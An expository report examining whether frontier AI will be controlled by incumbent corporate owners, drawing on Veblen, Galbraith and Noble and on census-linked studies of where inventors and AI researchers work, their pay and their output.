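# Do companies absorb the scientists who build powerful technology, and who then controls frontier AI?

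## The claim and the terms it uses

A common argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the same path as earlier inventions. Scientists create a powerful technology, large companies hire them and pay them well, and control over the technology passes to the companies. If this is right, how AI is used will depend much more on shareholders and company boards than on the scientists' own views.

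The argument is about frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. These companies need researchers who can design and train models, large amounts of training data, and compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that do the calculating. They also need money to pay for all of these, often long before a model earns anything.

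The argument has five premises.

- P1: Most people who invent powerful technologies work for companies they do not control.
- P2: Those companies own the results.
- P3: Pay gives the inventors the owners' interests.
- P4: Inventors therefore cannot or will not overrule the owners.
- P5: The owners of frontier AI are large companies that already existed.

The conclusion is that existing corporate owners will control frontier AI.

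Evidence for one premise does little to support the others. P1 is about where people work, P2 about law and contracts, and P3 about motives. P4 covers both whether inventors can overrule the owners, which depends on votes and on how easily the company could replace them, and whether they will, which depends on what they want. P3 bears only on what they want, since a researcher who dislikes the owners' plans but holds no shares may have no means of stopping them. P5 could be false even if P1 to P4 all hold, because the owners might be new companies or the scientists who founded them.

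In this report, a company has *absorbed* a scientist if the scientist does not control it but works for it or became wealthy mainly through it. An *incumbent* is a large, long-established company.

### Employment, wealth, ownership and control

The argument moves quickly between four concepts. Employment is a contract under which a person does a company's work for pay. Wealth is the value of what a person has. Ownership is legal title. The company owns its patents, machines and model files, and the shareholders own the company. Someone with a tenth of the shares does not own a tenth of the patents and cannot take them. Control is the ability to decide what the company does.

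A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries economic rights to part of the company's profits and value, and control rights, which are mainly votes to elect directors and to approve major decisions such as a sale. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A company can separate economic rights from control rights by issuing classes of shares with different voting powers, as Anthropic does. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and every other share has one vote, the founder has *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. This is more than half whenever *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If the founder's shares have ten votes each, for example, a little over 9% of all the shares is enough for a majority.

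Companies often pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or promises of shares. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. An employee with options on 1,000 shares at $10 each makes $40,000 before tax by using them when the shares trade at $50, and nothing if the price never rises above $10. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet set conditions, usually staying in the job for some time. Vesting is the schedule by which promised equity becomes the employee's own. If 4,800 units vest evenly over four years, a person who leaves after eighteen months keeps 1,800 and normally loses the other 3,000. Options and unvested units normally carry no votes, because their holder does not have the shares yet.

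Four hypothetical people show that someone can have some of these things without the rest. Ana, a salaried chemist, invents a catalyst that earns her employer $1 billion. Her contract gives the company the patent, and she gets a $20,000 bonus. She has a job, but no great wealth, no ownership of the catalyst and no say in what the company does with it.

Ben is an AI researcher with stock units worth $40 million. Until they vest he has no votes, and afterwards he may have one vote in ten thousand, or none if the company gives him non-voting shares. But he gets richer when the other owners do, as P3 describes.

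Chen is a founder-scientist, a researcher who starts a company and keeps control rights in it. She has sold 88% of the shares to investors to fund the company's growth. The 12% she kept carry ten votes per share, which gives her 58% of the votes. The investors will receive most of any profit, but she can replace the whole board. She also draws a salary, so anyone who counts scientists by employer will group her with Ana.

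Dara doesn't work for the company or own shares in it, but her firm makes the only part the company's product will run on, and she can attach conditions to the sale. How much she can demand depends on the company's outside option, the best alternative a person or company has if it leaves or refuses a deal. If no other supplier exists, Dara may have more influence over the product than most shareholders. A compute supplier could have similar influence over a frontier AI company, as could one of the company's own researchers if nobody else could do the work.

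### The older dispute over engineers and owners

Economists and historians argued about that last possibility long before AI. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), a set of papers reprinted from the magazine *The Dial*, Thorstein Veblen asked why engineers took orders from people who did not understand their work. In one of the papers, *The Captains of Finance and the Engineers* (1921), he wrote that in the early machine age the man who designed a factory's equipment often looked after its finances too. As industry grew more specialised, the two jobs separated. Engineers worked out what a factory could make and how, while business managers had the final word on how much it would make. By Veblen's time the engineers were indispensable, because without their constant attention the equipment would be "just so much junk". They were still employees, and the financiers who employed them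 held output down to keep prices up. Veblen mentioned estimates that engineers with a free hand could raise output by 300 to 1,200 per cent, but he gave no source for them. He thought that a strike by a tiny fraction of one per cent of the population could end the owners' control.

Veblen is much more doubtful about revolution in the book's last paper, *A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians* (1921), than in this passage. He wrote that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of such an overturn in America, and called the engineers "fairly contented subalterns". Owners kept a veto over the engineers because they could fire any engineer who disobeyed, and because the engineers worked as scattered individuals who had never met to agree on anything. The engineers could disable industry within a few weeks, but they lacked the public consent and the active support from transport and factory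 workers that they would need to run it afterwards.

Veblen therefore accepted P1, P2 and half of P4. He thought engineers acting together could overrule the owners but would not try. Pay mattered less in his explanation than in P3, and habit mattered more, since older engineers had spent their careers working for financiers and had come to see industry as a way of making money. Giving the engineers shares would not have satisfied him either, because he objected to what he called absentee ownership. His definition covered every corporation, and even an owner who works in the business alongside other people, so Chen would count as an absentee owner.

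Applied to AI, Veblen's account implies that researchers could halt a frontier AI company but will seldom try, because each bargains alone and most are comfortable. It also implies that after a walkout they would have the same problem as his engineers, who needed other people's cooperation to build anything.

In *The New Industrial State* (1967), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that power had already moved to technical staff, without any strike. Economists call land, labour and capital "factors of production", and Galbraith held that power goes to whichever factor is hardest to obtain or replace. That factor has the most inelastic supply at the margin, meaning that offering a higher price brings companies very little more of it. Until about two centuries ago it was land. It became capital when settlers found new land overseas and industry began to need expensive machinery. By the middle of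 the twentieth century, large companies could finance themselves out of their own profits. A later edition of the book gives figures for 1976, when businesses in the United States saved $198 billion and individuals saved $78 billion. But companies could not supply themselves with specialists organised to work well together. Galbraith called this group the technostructure. It included everyone who brought specialised knowledge to a group decision, from senior executives down to the point where routine work began.

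An important decision in a modern company draws on facts that no single person has, so a group makes it. A superior who wants to reverse the decision needs to know what the group knew, which means asking another group of specialists. Galbraith faced this problem when he ran American price controls early in the Second World War. Proposals reached him after lawyers, economists and accountants had worked on them, and he found himself "nearly helpless" to alter them. His best-known example is the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the atomic bomb. He wrote that the physicist Enrico Fermi and a few colleagues could have ended the project at several early stages, whereas General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could have been replaced at any moment without loss. The example concerns the power to stop the work and does not show that Fermi could decide what to do with a finished bomb.

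Galbraith thought shareholders had lost almost all control. He called their vote "valueless" because a vote for the management was unnecessary and a vote against it was futile. He told the story of John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family held 14.9% of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929. Rockefeller set out to remove the company's chairman over a bribery scandal, and needed a great deal of money and a campaign for other shareholders' votes to do it. Galbraith took this as a sign of how weak owners had become. But Rockefeller won, so the story can just as well support the opposite view, that votes decide who runs a company once an owner is angry enough to use them.

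His theory also directly challenges P3. As Skidelsky (1996) summarised it in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, the technostructure wanted security for itself and growth for the firm, which differed from the shareholders' goal of profit. Paying staff in equity is one way for owners to close that gap, so the theory may describe salaried engineers better than it describes people like Ben.

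Galbraith argued that modern technology works by taking "quite ordinary men", training them narrowly and deeply, and combining what they know, which "dispenses with the need for genius". He did not mean that star scientists held power, since on his view any single researcher could be replaced but the organisation could not. An AI company that could not manage without one particular person would be a counterexample.

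Criticizing the book in 1968, the political theorist Ralph Miliband doubted that resources could be so concentrated while power was not. The economics blog Digitopoly (2017) noted that competitors from Japan and elsewhere, and later the internet, disrupted the world of secure giant companies that Galbraith had described. His son James K. Galbraith, also an economist, answered some of these criticisms in a foreword to the book's 2007 edition, but conceded that as late as 1978 his father still believed banks and investors were losing their power to decide which companies got money. High interest rates soon restored that power.

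Galbraith's rule allows for this reversal. In a footnote he wrote that when capital is scarce, managers must defer to the banks and sometimes let them take part in decisions. Under his rule, then, control of AI depends on which resource is scarcest. If skilled researchers are the scarcest thing a frontier AI company needs, they would have the most power and P4 would fail. If money or compute is scarcer, power would go to whoever supplies it, and the researchers' knowledge would count for less.

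The historian David Noble, in *America by Design* (1977), asked how engineers came to want what companies wanted. DeSimone's review, *The Engineers in the Price System* (1979), traces his argument. Between 1880 and 1920, a few giant companies came to control the American electrical and chemical industries, partly by combining to control important patents. In the same decades, engineering became a university profession. Most engineers could no longer own a business or work as independent consultants, and the best-paid careers led through a large company into management. William Wickenden's study of engineering education in the 1920s found that two-thirds of graduates since 1884 had followed this path, which he thought healthy. Companies needed engineers' knowledge, and engineers needed laboratories, money and staff to use it. The large companies, in Noble's words, "had secured a monopoly on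 these".

Noble thought that competing for promotion made it harder for engineers to act together, and that planning for a management career made each of them less inclined to judge the company from outside. They then helped to remake technical education, industrial research and the patent system to suit their employers. Most reform-minded engineers understood that they "had to choose between being radical and being engineers". This counts against the hope that Veblen placed in the younger generation, since Noble's history covers the years when Veblen saw them becoming restless.

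DeSimone admired Noble's account of the engineering profession but thought the economics behind it thin. Noble gave the growth of the electrical industry only a few pages, mostly about patents, and left out figures on profits and plant size. That left him without a good reply to Alfred Chandler, a business historian who published *The Visible Hand* in the same year as Noble's book. Chandler held that giant companies lasted only in industries that needed a lot of capital and energy for production and a large organisation to sell their products. If he was right, the technology itself favoured large companies, and engineers would have ended up working for them whatever their loyalties. Frontier AI is so expensive to develop that it raises the same question of whether the technology itself favours large companies.

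If Noble's argument applies to AI, open conflict between researchers and owners will be rare, because companies will have shaped the researchers' training and ambitions before anyone offers them shares. Equity would then matter less than P3 implies. Cutting researchers' pay would not make them independent as long as the equipment they need is inside the companies. The relevant evidence is whether a good researcher could do the same work outside them.

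The two older books have similar implications for P5. Veblen described the designer who also managed the money as a feature of industry's early years, and Galbraith thought the individual entrepreneur survived only in smaller companies and in large ones that had not yet matured. Both writers would expect today's founder-scientists to lose control as their companies grow. A founder with ten votes a share, like Chen, has legal protection against losing control.

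## How many inventors work for large companies

In the late nineteenth century an American inventor could make a living without an employer. A patent gives its holder the sole right to make and sell an invention for a limited time. The holder can sell that right or license it, letting others use the invention for a fee. The economic historians Naomi Lamoreaux and Kenneth Sokoloff studied this market, in which patent lawyers and agents introduced inventors to buyers. Talented inventors could therefore specialise in invention and leave manufacturing to others.

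Lamoreaux and Sokoloff also followed later generations of highly productive inventors and found that more and more of them formed long-term ties with particular companies. In the north-eastern states this usually meant a job in a large company, while inventors in the Midwest more often became owners or senior officers of companies that carried their own names. P1 fits the north-eastern inventors well, but the midwestern ones had more in common with Chen, the founder-scientist in the earlier example. In the early twentieth century, large companies with research laboratories and small entrepreneurial companies both received a growing share of patents.

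Independent invention also lasted longer than many people assumed. In December 1927 the *New York Times* quoted William Kinnan, a senior official at the US Patent Office, who thought people were quite wrong to say that "the day of the genius in the garret is done". *The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930* (Nicholas, 2010) found that independent inventors still received over half of American patents by 1930. That was more than three times as many as companies with research and development (R&D) departments received, so those companies must have had less than a quarter of all patents. Later patents often cited the independents' work, which suggests that it was good, and companies with laboratories kept buying inventions from outside.

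Independent inventors were also common outside the United States. Nicholas (2011), in *Independent invention during the rise of the corporate economy*, estimated that they accounted for about half of patents in both Britain and Japan by 1930. In the United States, according to Hintz's *The Post-Heroic Generation*, individuals received more patents than companies did until 1933, and still received 46.5% in 1950.

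These figures count patents, which are an imperfect guide to where people worked. An employee whose company did not claim the patent may be counted as an independent inventor, and a laboratory engineer whose work stayed secret is not counted at all. This second problem has grown. *Did R&D Firms Used to Patent?* (Nicholas, 2011) found patents for 59% of 2,777 companies that appeared in surveys of industrial research between 1921 and 1938, a much higher share than among modern companies that do R&D.

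*Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) finds that teams of engineers in company laboratories began to replace craftsmen in the 1920s. It links nearly all US patents from 1856 to 1945 to census records and surveys of industrial laboratories. Large companies overshadowed independent inventors for decades after 1950. *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* describes a revival of independent inventors around 2000 and uses Steve Jobs of Apple as one example.

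### Inventors in the census records

Famous founders like Jobs may not be typical. To find out where inventors in general work, Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, linked the people named on US patents to job records at the US Census Bureau. A patent gives only an inventor's name, city and state, which often fit several people, so for most matches they also checked that the person had a job at the company that owned the patent. The resulting data cover about 760,000 inventors, 3.6 million patents and nearly 35 million quarterly job observations from 45 states between 2000 and 2016.

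An incumbent here is a company at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and a young company is one no more than five years old. Many companies are neither. The share of inventors working for incumbents rose from 48.9% in 2000 to 57.3% in 2016, while the share at young companies fell from 14% to 7.5%. Incumbents accounted for only about 38% of all American jobs over the period, so inventors were already more likely than American workers overall to work for one. The trend probably began well before 2000. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2025), in *Measuring the Characteristics and Employment Dynamics of U.S. Inventors*, reported that the share of inventors whose patents belonged to the largest patent owners rose from about 34% in 1980 to 47% in 2018.

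Inventors also became less likely to start companies. About 0.64% of them did so in 2000, and that yearly rate fell by roughly 44% over the period. Among "superstar" inventors, the ones with the most heavily cited patents, it fell by 57%. Companies founded by inventors start with 8.1 employees on average, compared with 5.7 for other new companies, and those that survive to age five grow by nearly 70%, compared with 41%.

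Akcigit and Goldschlag had no data on who held shares or votes in a new company, so they counted a person as a founder if the company paid them from its first day and they were among its top earners in the first year. That definition includes a well-paid first employee and misses a founder who took no salary.

The rise from 49% to 57% matters less for P1 than it first appears to, because P1 is about whether inventors control the companies they work for, and most people at a three-year-old company have a boss too. Only about 9% of the inventors in these records started a business at any time during the period, so P1 was true of the great majority of them in both 2000 and 2016. The rise is more relevant to P5, because it shows inventors moving towards companies that are already large and old. People who work alone, without a payroll, leave no job record, so the figures somewhat overstate the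 share of all inventors who are employees.

### Joining an incumbent or a young company

Akcigit and Goldschlag also asked what happens to inventors after they join an incumbent. Simply comparing inventors at incumbents with those at young companies would mislead, because the two groups may differ in age, field and ability. Inventors at incumbents file slightly more patent applications, but other patents cite their work less.

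The economists paired each inventor who joined a young company with one who joined an incumbent in the same quarter and sector and had a similar record in each of the previous four years. If several people fitted, they chose the one closest in age and past record. They then compared how much each member of the pair changed after the move, and repeated the exercise for each outcome.

Before moving, both groups averaged about 0.6 patent applications a year, counting only those that eventually succeeded. After the move, people who joined young companies filed about 0.13 fewer a year and those who joined incumbents filed about 0.165 fewer, after adjustment for age and other factors. The difference of 0.036 is about 6% of what the incumbents' recruits had filed before. The table gives the differences for all the outcomes.

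| Outcome after the move | Inventors who joined incumbents, compared with those who joined young companies |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Successful patent applications | 6% lower |
| Citations from later patents | 11.9% lower |
| Citations per application | 11.3% lower |
| Independent claims, a measure of how much a patent covers | 5.4% lower |
| Share of citations that go to the employer's own earlier patents | 37.7% higher |

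The paper's headline figure, a 6 to 11% fall in innovative output, comes from these comparisons. The earnings gap narrowed from 15% in the year of the move to about 11% four years later, while the gap in applications widened over time to about 8%.

Promotion out of research and into management does not explain the results, because inventors at young companies were more likely to be managers (31%) than those at incumbents (23%). The recession that began in 2007 does not explain them either, because hires from 2005 and 2006 alone showed a similar pattern.

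But the comparison is not an experiment, and Akcigit and Goldschlag wrote that their estimates are not causal. The economists chose two groups with nearly identical records before the move, but the groups might still have had different futures in the same job. Nobody recorded why each person took the job, what other offers they had, or which ideas they brought with them. The earnings data include bonuses and, in most states, stock options, but not the value of shares that a person still holds. Someone at a start-up with a modest salary and a lot of equity could be much better off than their recorded earnings imply, or the equity could end up worthless.

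For the economy as a whole, the implied effect is modest. Akcigit and Goldschlag calculated that the shift towards incumbents went with 0.6% more patent applications and 5.3% fewer citations. (NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* (2023), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the rise in applications as almost 6%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

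### Paying for an idea in order to shelve it

To explain why a large company would pay more for people who then invent less, Akcigit and Goldschlag start from an argument that the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. A company that already dominates a market gains less from a better product than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces profits the company already makes. Economists call this the replacement effect. *The Arrow Replacement Effect and the Dynamics of US Inventors* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Arrow: "The preinvention monopoly power acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation."

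Suppose an incumbent makes $100 million from a product. An inventor at a start-up has an idea for a better version that would earn $120 million but cost $50 million to bring to market. If the start-up launches it, the start-up makes $70 million and drives the incumbent out of business. If the incumbent had the idea instead, launching it would also make $70 million, but the incumbent would lose the $100 million it makes now, so it does better by keeping the old product.

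The incumbent would still like to hire the inventor, because otherwise it loses everything. The start-up can offer her at most $70 million, which is all it would make from the idea. The incumbent can go as high as $100 million. In the model, they settle somewhere between the two, depending on how well each side bargains. If the inventor's bargaining power is *s*, a number between 0 and 1, her pay is

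*s* × 100 + (1 − *s*) × 70.

With equal bargaining power, *s* is one half and she gets $85 million. The incumbent keeps $15 million and shelves the idea. If the incumbent had never met her, she would have received $35 million, half of the start-up's $70 million. If she owns the start-up, launching the product would give her $70 million, so she still does better by accepting the incumbent's $85 million.

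The result depends on the cost of launching. If launching cost $10 million, the incumbent would make $110 million from the new product, more than it makes now, so it would launch it. If launching cost $130 million, nobody would do it. An incumbent buys the idea and shelves it only when the cost lies between the extra profit, here $20 million, and the whole profit from the new product, $120 million. Akcigit and Goldschlag assumed that costs fall in this range, which they considered the most realistic case. The incumbent must also come across the inventor in time, which in the model depends on chance.

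Shelving an idea like this is not always a loss to society. In the example, the launch costs $50 million and adds $20 million in profit, so it is worthwhile only if customers gain at least $30 million from the better product, or if later inventors build on it.

*Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023), a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, gives the incumbents' motive as "to stifle innovation", a much firmer claim than the data support. The higher pay and fewer patents match the model's predictions, but the records contain no example of a shelved idea. A company could also patent an invention and never use it, and its inventors would still look productive in these data. A better test would be whether output falls most among recruits whose earlier work threatened the incumbent's own products.

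### Other reasons for the same pattern

Selection is the most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in output. People who want steady work and a higher salary may prefer large companies and be less interested in taking risks on a new idea. A large company may also knowingly hire someone whose best ideas are behind them, because it wants their experience. In either case, the company did not cause the fall. Akcigit and Goldschlag matched people on age and past patents, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because someone whose best ideas are behind them could have the same patent record as someone about to do their best work.

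Another possibility is that inventors at incumbents do useful work that patents measure badly. If a company sells 50 million units of a product each year, an improvement that saves a dollar on each one is worth $50 million a year, even if no later patent cites it. The rise in citations to the employer's own patents fits this explanation because it suggests that inventors were improving what the company already had. Large companies own more patents, so some of these citations would happen by chance, but Akcigit and Goldschlag simulated this effect and found that it explained only about a tenth of the increase. But work to defend an existing product against competitors could produce the same citations.

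Large companies may also be better places for some kinds of invention. An inventor who wants to work on a project that needs twenty specialists and expensive equipment has to go where those are. This is close to Galbraith's view that power had passed to organised groups of specialists because no individual knew enough. Akcigit and Goldschlag found that inventors with more collaborators earned more, which offers a little support. Teamwork can explain why inventors moved towards large companies and why those companies paid them well. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in their output after they arrived, unless large teams make each person's contribution harder to see in the patent record.

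Each of these explanations could be true of some inventors. There is strong evidence that inventors have become concentrated in large, old companies, but weak evidence that those companies hire them to bury their ideas.

### What happens to inventors when companies merge

Inventors can also end up in a larger company without changing jobs, if their employer buys another company or is bought. *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) uses the same kind of census records to study about 3,000 mergers and acquisitions between American companies from 2005 to 2020. It follows 21,500 inventors at the acquired companies and 109,000 at the buyers. It compares each of them with an inventor of the same age and industry, with similar earnings, patents and employer size, whose company had not been through a merger in the five years before or after.

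After a merger, inventors on both sides produced about 0.1 fewer patents a year, a fall of 12 to 14%. Inventors at the acquired companies earned about 5% more in the first year, but about 5% less than the comparison group within a few years. Earnings fell by 2 to 5% for inventors at the buyers. After five years, they were also 10% less likely to have moved to another company.

He and Xue attributed this to the loss of a rival bidder. Suppose two competing companies have one inventor each. One inventor succeeds, and her idea is worth $100 million to her employer and $60 million to its rival. Her employer must pay her at least $60 million to keep her. If she can also bargain for half of the remaining $40 million, she gets $80 million. If the companies had merged, her best alternative would be a buyer elsewhere who offers only $20 million. She would get that plus half of the remaining $80 million,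 or $60 million in total. Because she can expect less from success, she has less reason to work hard. In their model, a merger can also give inventors more reason to work hard, for instance if the two companies' inventions are much more valuable together.

Companies already in trouble may be more likely to merge, which would make mergers look harmful even if they were not. He and Xue repeated the analysis for mergers that were announced but never completed, and found no significant effect on patents or earnings. They also found larger falls where both companies were important employers in an inventor's own technical field, even among inventors who worked for the same company in the same area. Trouble at the company as a whole cannot easily explain that difference. These tests make their case for cause and effect stronger than that of Akcigit and Goldschlag's study of hiring. The loss of important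 inventions may still be smaller than the 12 to 14% suggests, because most of the missing patents would have attracted few citations, although highly cited patents became rarer too.

Inventors earned more after joining an incumbent in one study and less after a merger in the other. Both results fit the idea that inventors' pay depends on their outside options. An incumbent pays well when it has to outbid someone, and a merger may remove the only other company that would have made an offer. The buyers in He and Xue's study also ended up with more patents in total even though each inventor produced less, because fewer inventors left. He and Xue compared their results with earlier research on "killer acquisitions" in the drug industry, in which a company buys a potential competitor to stop it becoming a threat. That research is more direct evidence of shelving than the records of individual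 inventors are.

### Patent holders and the builders of powerful technologies

A person needs only one patent, however minor, to appear in Akcigit and Goldschlag's data. They acknowledged that many patents are worth little and that many innovations are not patented. The job records cover private companies and state and local government, but exclude the federal government and inventors who live abroad. An AI researcher who publishes a new method without patenting it, or whose employer keeps it secret, may not count as an inventor. The movement of AI researchers from universities into companies is a separate change from the one these records describe.

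The superstar inventors are probably the closest group in the data to the people P1 has in mind. About 88% of them are in the top tenth of American earners and 19% are in the top hundredth. The share of them working at young companies fell more than the share of other inventors did, so the trend towards older companies is not limited to people with minor patents. But citations measure influence on later patents, and a heavily cited patent may cover an improvement to a printer rather than a powerful technology.

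The census categories also fit frontier AI companies badly. In 2026, Anthropic (founded in 2021) would still count as young, OpenAI (2015) would be neither young nor an incumbent, and Google (1998) would be an incumbent. A researcher could do much the same work at all three and be counted in a different group at each.

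## How AI researchers moved from universities to companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses published papers to identify AI researchers because patent records miss so many of them. It matches authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic publications, to US census job records, and follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Goldschlag, who worked with Akcigit on the study of inventors, is also a coauthor. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

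A person counts as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most is artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. The data include them from their first paper. "Industry" means any employer other than a college, university, business school or computer training school, so hospitals and banks count.

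On these definitions, the share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The 68% includes, for example, someone who published one computer vision paper as a student and now writes payroll software. This helps to explain why industry's share of AI papers was much lower, rising from 27% to 32%. Its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

The number of AI researchers at universities grew from about 3,800 in the first years of the data to about 12,000 in the last, while the number in industry grew from about 3,500 to 22,500. Only a small share of university researchers left each year, although it rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s. In 2021, 6.6% of those under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over.

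Many others joined a company before they had held a permanent university job. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online career profiles to follow about 150,000 people around the world who had published at computer science conferences. Three years after finishing their PhDs, 61% of the 2005 graduates were working in academia, compared with 47% of the 2020 graduates. The share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift towards these companies was slightly faster among graduates of the top 50 departments.

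### Who builds the leading models

Far more people have published on AI than build the most capable models. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far companies had taken over that smaller field, using a model's size as a rough guide to its capability. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across twenty standard tests of AI performance, a company, alone or with a university, had the best model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

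Companies still built nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and the research organisation Epoch AI found none that originated in a university. "Notable" models are a broader set than the largest ones, so a lower company share among them does not show that universities recovered.

In terms of employment, P1 therefore describes the builders of leading models better than it describes AI researchers in general. Neither the census study nor the counts of models can show whether these builders control their employers. In 2013 the University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up to Google and went to work there with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, which is absorption in the sense used here. But Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and the census categories would put him in "industry" both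 before and after the move.

### Pay at the top

An AI researcher at the 99th percentile of industry pay made about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. A university researcher at the same percentile made $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021. The gap grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. For scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only about two-thirds.

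These pay figures are for a small elite. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research in industry earned an average of $158,000 a year and women $113,000, compared with $93,000 and $77,000 at universities. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation over the whole period, but Akcigit and colleagues thought much of the fall came from a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less. As in the inventor study, the earnings records understate the pay of anyone still holding a lot of equity.

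### Which companies they joined

Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers increasingly chose incumbents, defined almost exactly as in the inventor study. Before 2017, 2.6% of university researchers under 40 left for incumbents each year, and another 2.6% left for other employers. Afterwards, the rate for incumbents rose to 3.8%, while the rate for other employers did not change.

The economists linked the change to the transformer, an AI model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that improves greatly with more data and computing. But the rise may be partly due to the study's 20-year minimum age for incumbents. Google reached that age soon after 2017, so a researcher who joined it in 2015 probably counted as going to a non-incumbent, and one who joined in 2019 as going to an incumbent. Meta, founded in 2004, was too young to be an incumbent in any year of the study.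 For P5, it matters more that about four in ten of the young researchers who left still went to employers outside the incumbent group.

In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) picked about 2,000 of the most cited academic AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers who took jobs in the United States. Among those in industry, the share working for big technology companies rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023. Nearly four-fifths still worked elsewhere that year, in fields including consulting, finance and manufacturing.

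That average combines different kinds of careers. Baviskar and colleagues sorted careers into five types, one of which consisted of 863 recent graduates. Of these, 82% had started at a big technology company, and about the same share were still at one in the latest records. The data are preliminary and cannot show whether the other four-fifths were building AI or using it. The distinction matters because a scientist who improves a bank's fraud detection has little bearing on who controls frontier AI.

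### What changes after the move

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so this comparison is fairer than one between leavers and people who did not move. The study included only leavers who stayed in industry for at least four years, so the results exclude anyone who returned sooner.

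| Outcome | Leavers' average before the move | Change after three years, relative to people who moved between universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.09 | about 65% fewer |
| Chance of publishing any paper in a year | 65% | 30 percentage points lower |
| Patents a year | 0.06 | 530% more |
| Chance of receiving any patent in a year | 4% | 6 percentage points higher |
| Yearly earnings, in 2015 dollars | about $57,000 | 63% higher |

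The 530% increase in patents starts from a very small number. At 0.06 patents a year, a researcher would receive one about every seventeen years. A 530% increase multiplies that rate by 6.3, to about 0.38 a year, or one patent every two to three years. Papers fell by more in absolute terms, from 2.09 a year to about 0.74, so a typical researcher who left lost more than one paper a year and gained about a third of a patent. The patent estimate is also imprecise because patents were so rare. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from about 120% to about 1,700%. The interval for papers is a fall of 57% to 71%.

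The 63% earnings figure measures how much faster the leavers' pay grew, and they started lower, at about $57,000 a year compared with about $90,000 for people who moved between universities. Some of that 63% is probably the ordinary raise people get when they leave a badly paid research post for their first well-paid job. But scientists of all kinds who left universities gained only 23% on the same measure, so the AI researchers who left did unusually well.

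Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop in publications using different data. Five years after joining one of the six big companies, researchers published about 57% less than those who took tenure-track jobs. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their papers on other computer science by 65%. Before the move, those who joined companies had been increasing their output faster than the others, perhaps to attract an offer. The 57% figure overstates the loss if that was the reason, but understates it if their output would have kept growing faster anyway.

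### Moves since 2021

The census records end before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and evidence on the hiring boom that followed is thinner. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) used a large database of publications to show that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave, especially for major technology companies.

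Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, reported from that study that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The estimate comes from a statistical model of nearly seven million papers. It compares two extreme groups that differ in both age and reputation, and it doesn't show how many people leave. For example, if one veteran in a thousand moved each year, one in ten of the young stars would. Age alone makes a smaller difference in the census records, where researchers under 40 left at about six times the rate of older ones.

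Schneier, a security specialist, and Sanders also wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were as high as $650 billion. Some hiring now takes place between companies through "reverse acquihires", in which a large company recruits a start-up's best people without buying the start-up. These deals do not take anyone from a university, but they could still strengthen P5 because they move researchers from young companies to incumbents.

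### Pay or computing power

Companies offer AI researchers more money and far more compute. A university with a rich donor could match the salaries, but if researchers leave for the compute, they are in the position of Noble's engineers, and their only good outside option is another company with its own chips.

Academic AI researchers are short of computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey does not show why some researchers leave universities.

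The timing is weak evidence that pay doesn't fully explain the shift towards incumbents. Top industry pay began to rise steeply in the early 2010s, when researchers showed that large neural networks could recognise images far better than older methods. The shift towards incumbents came later, after the transformer made scale more valuable. But the companies with the most compute could also pay the most, and the effect of Google's age makes the causes even harder to separate.

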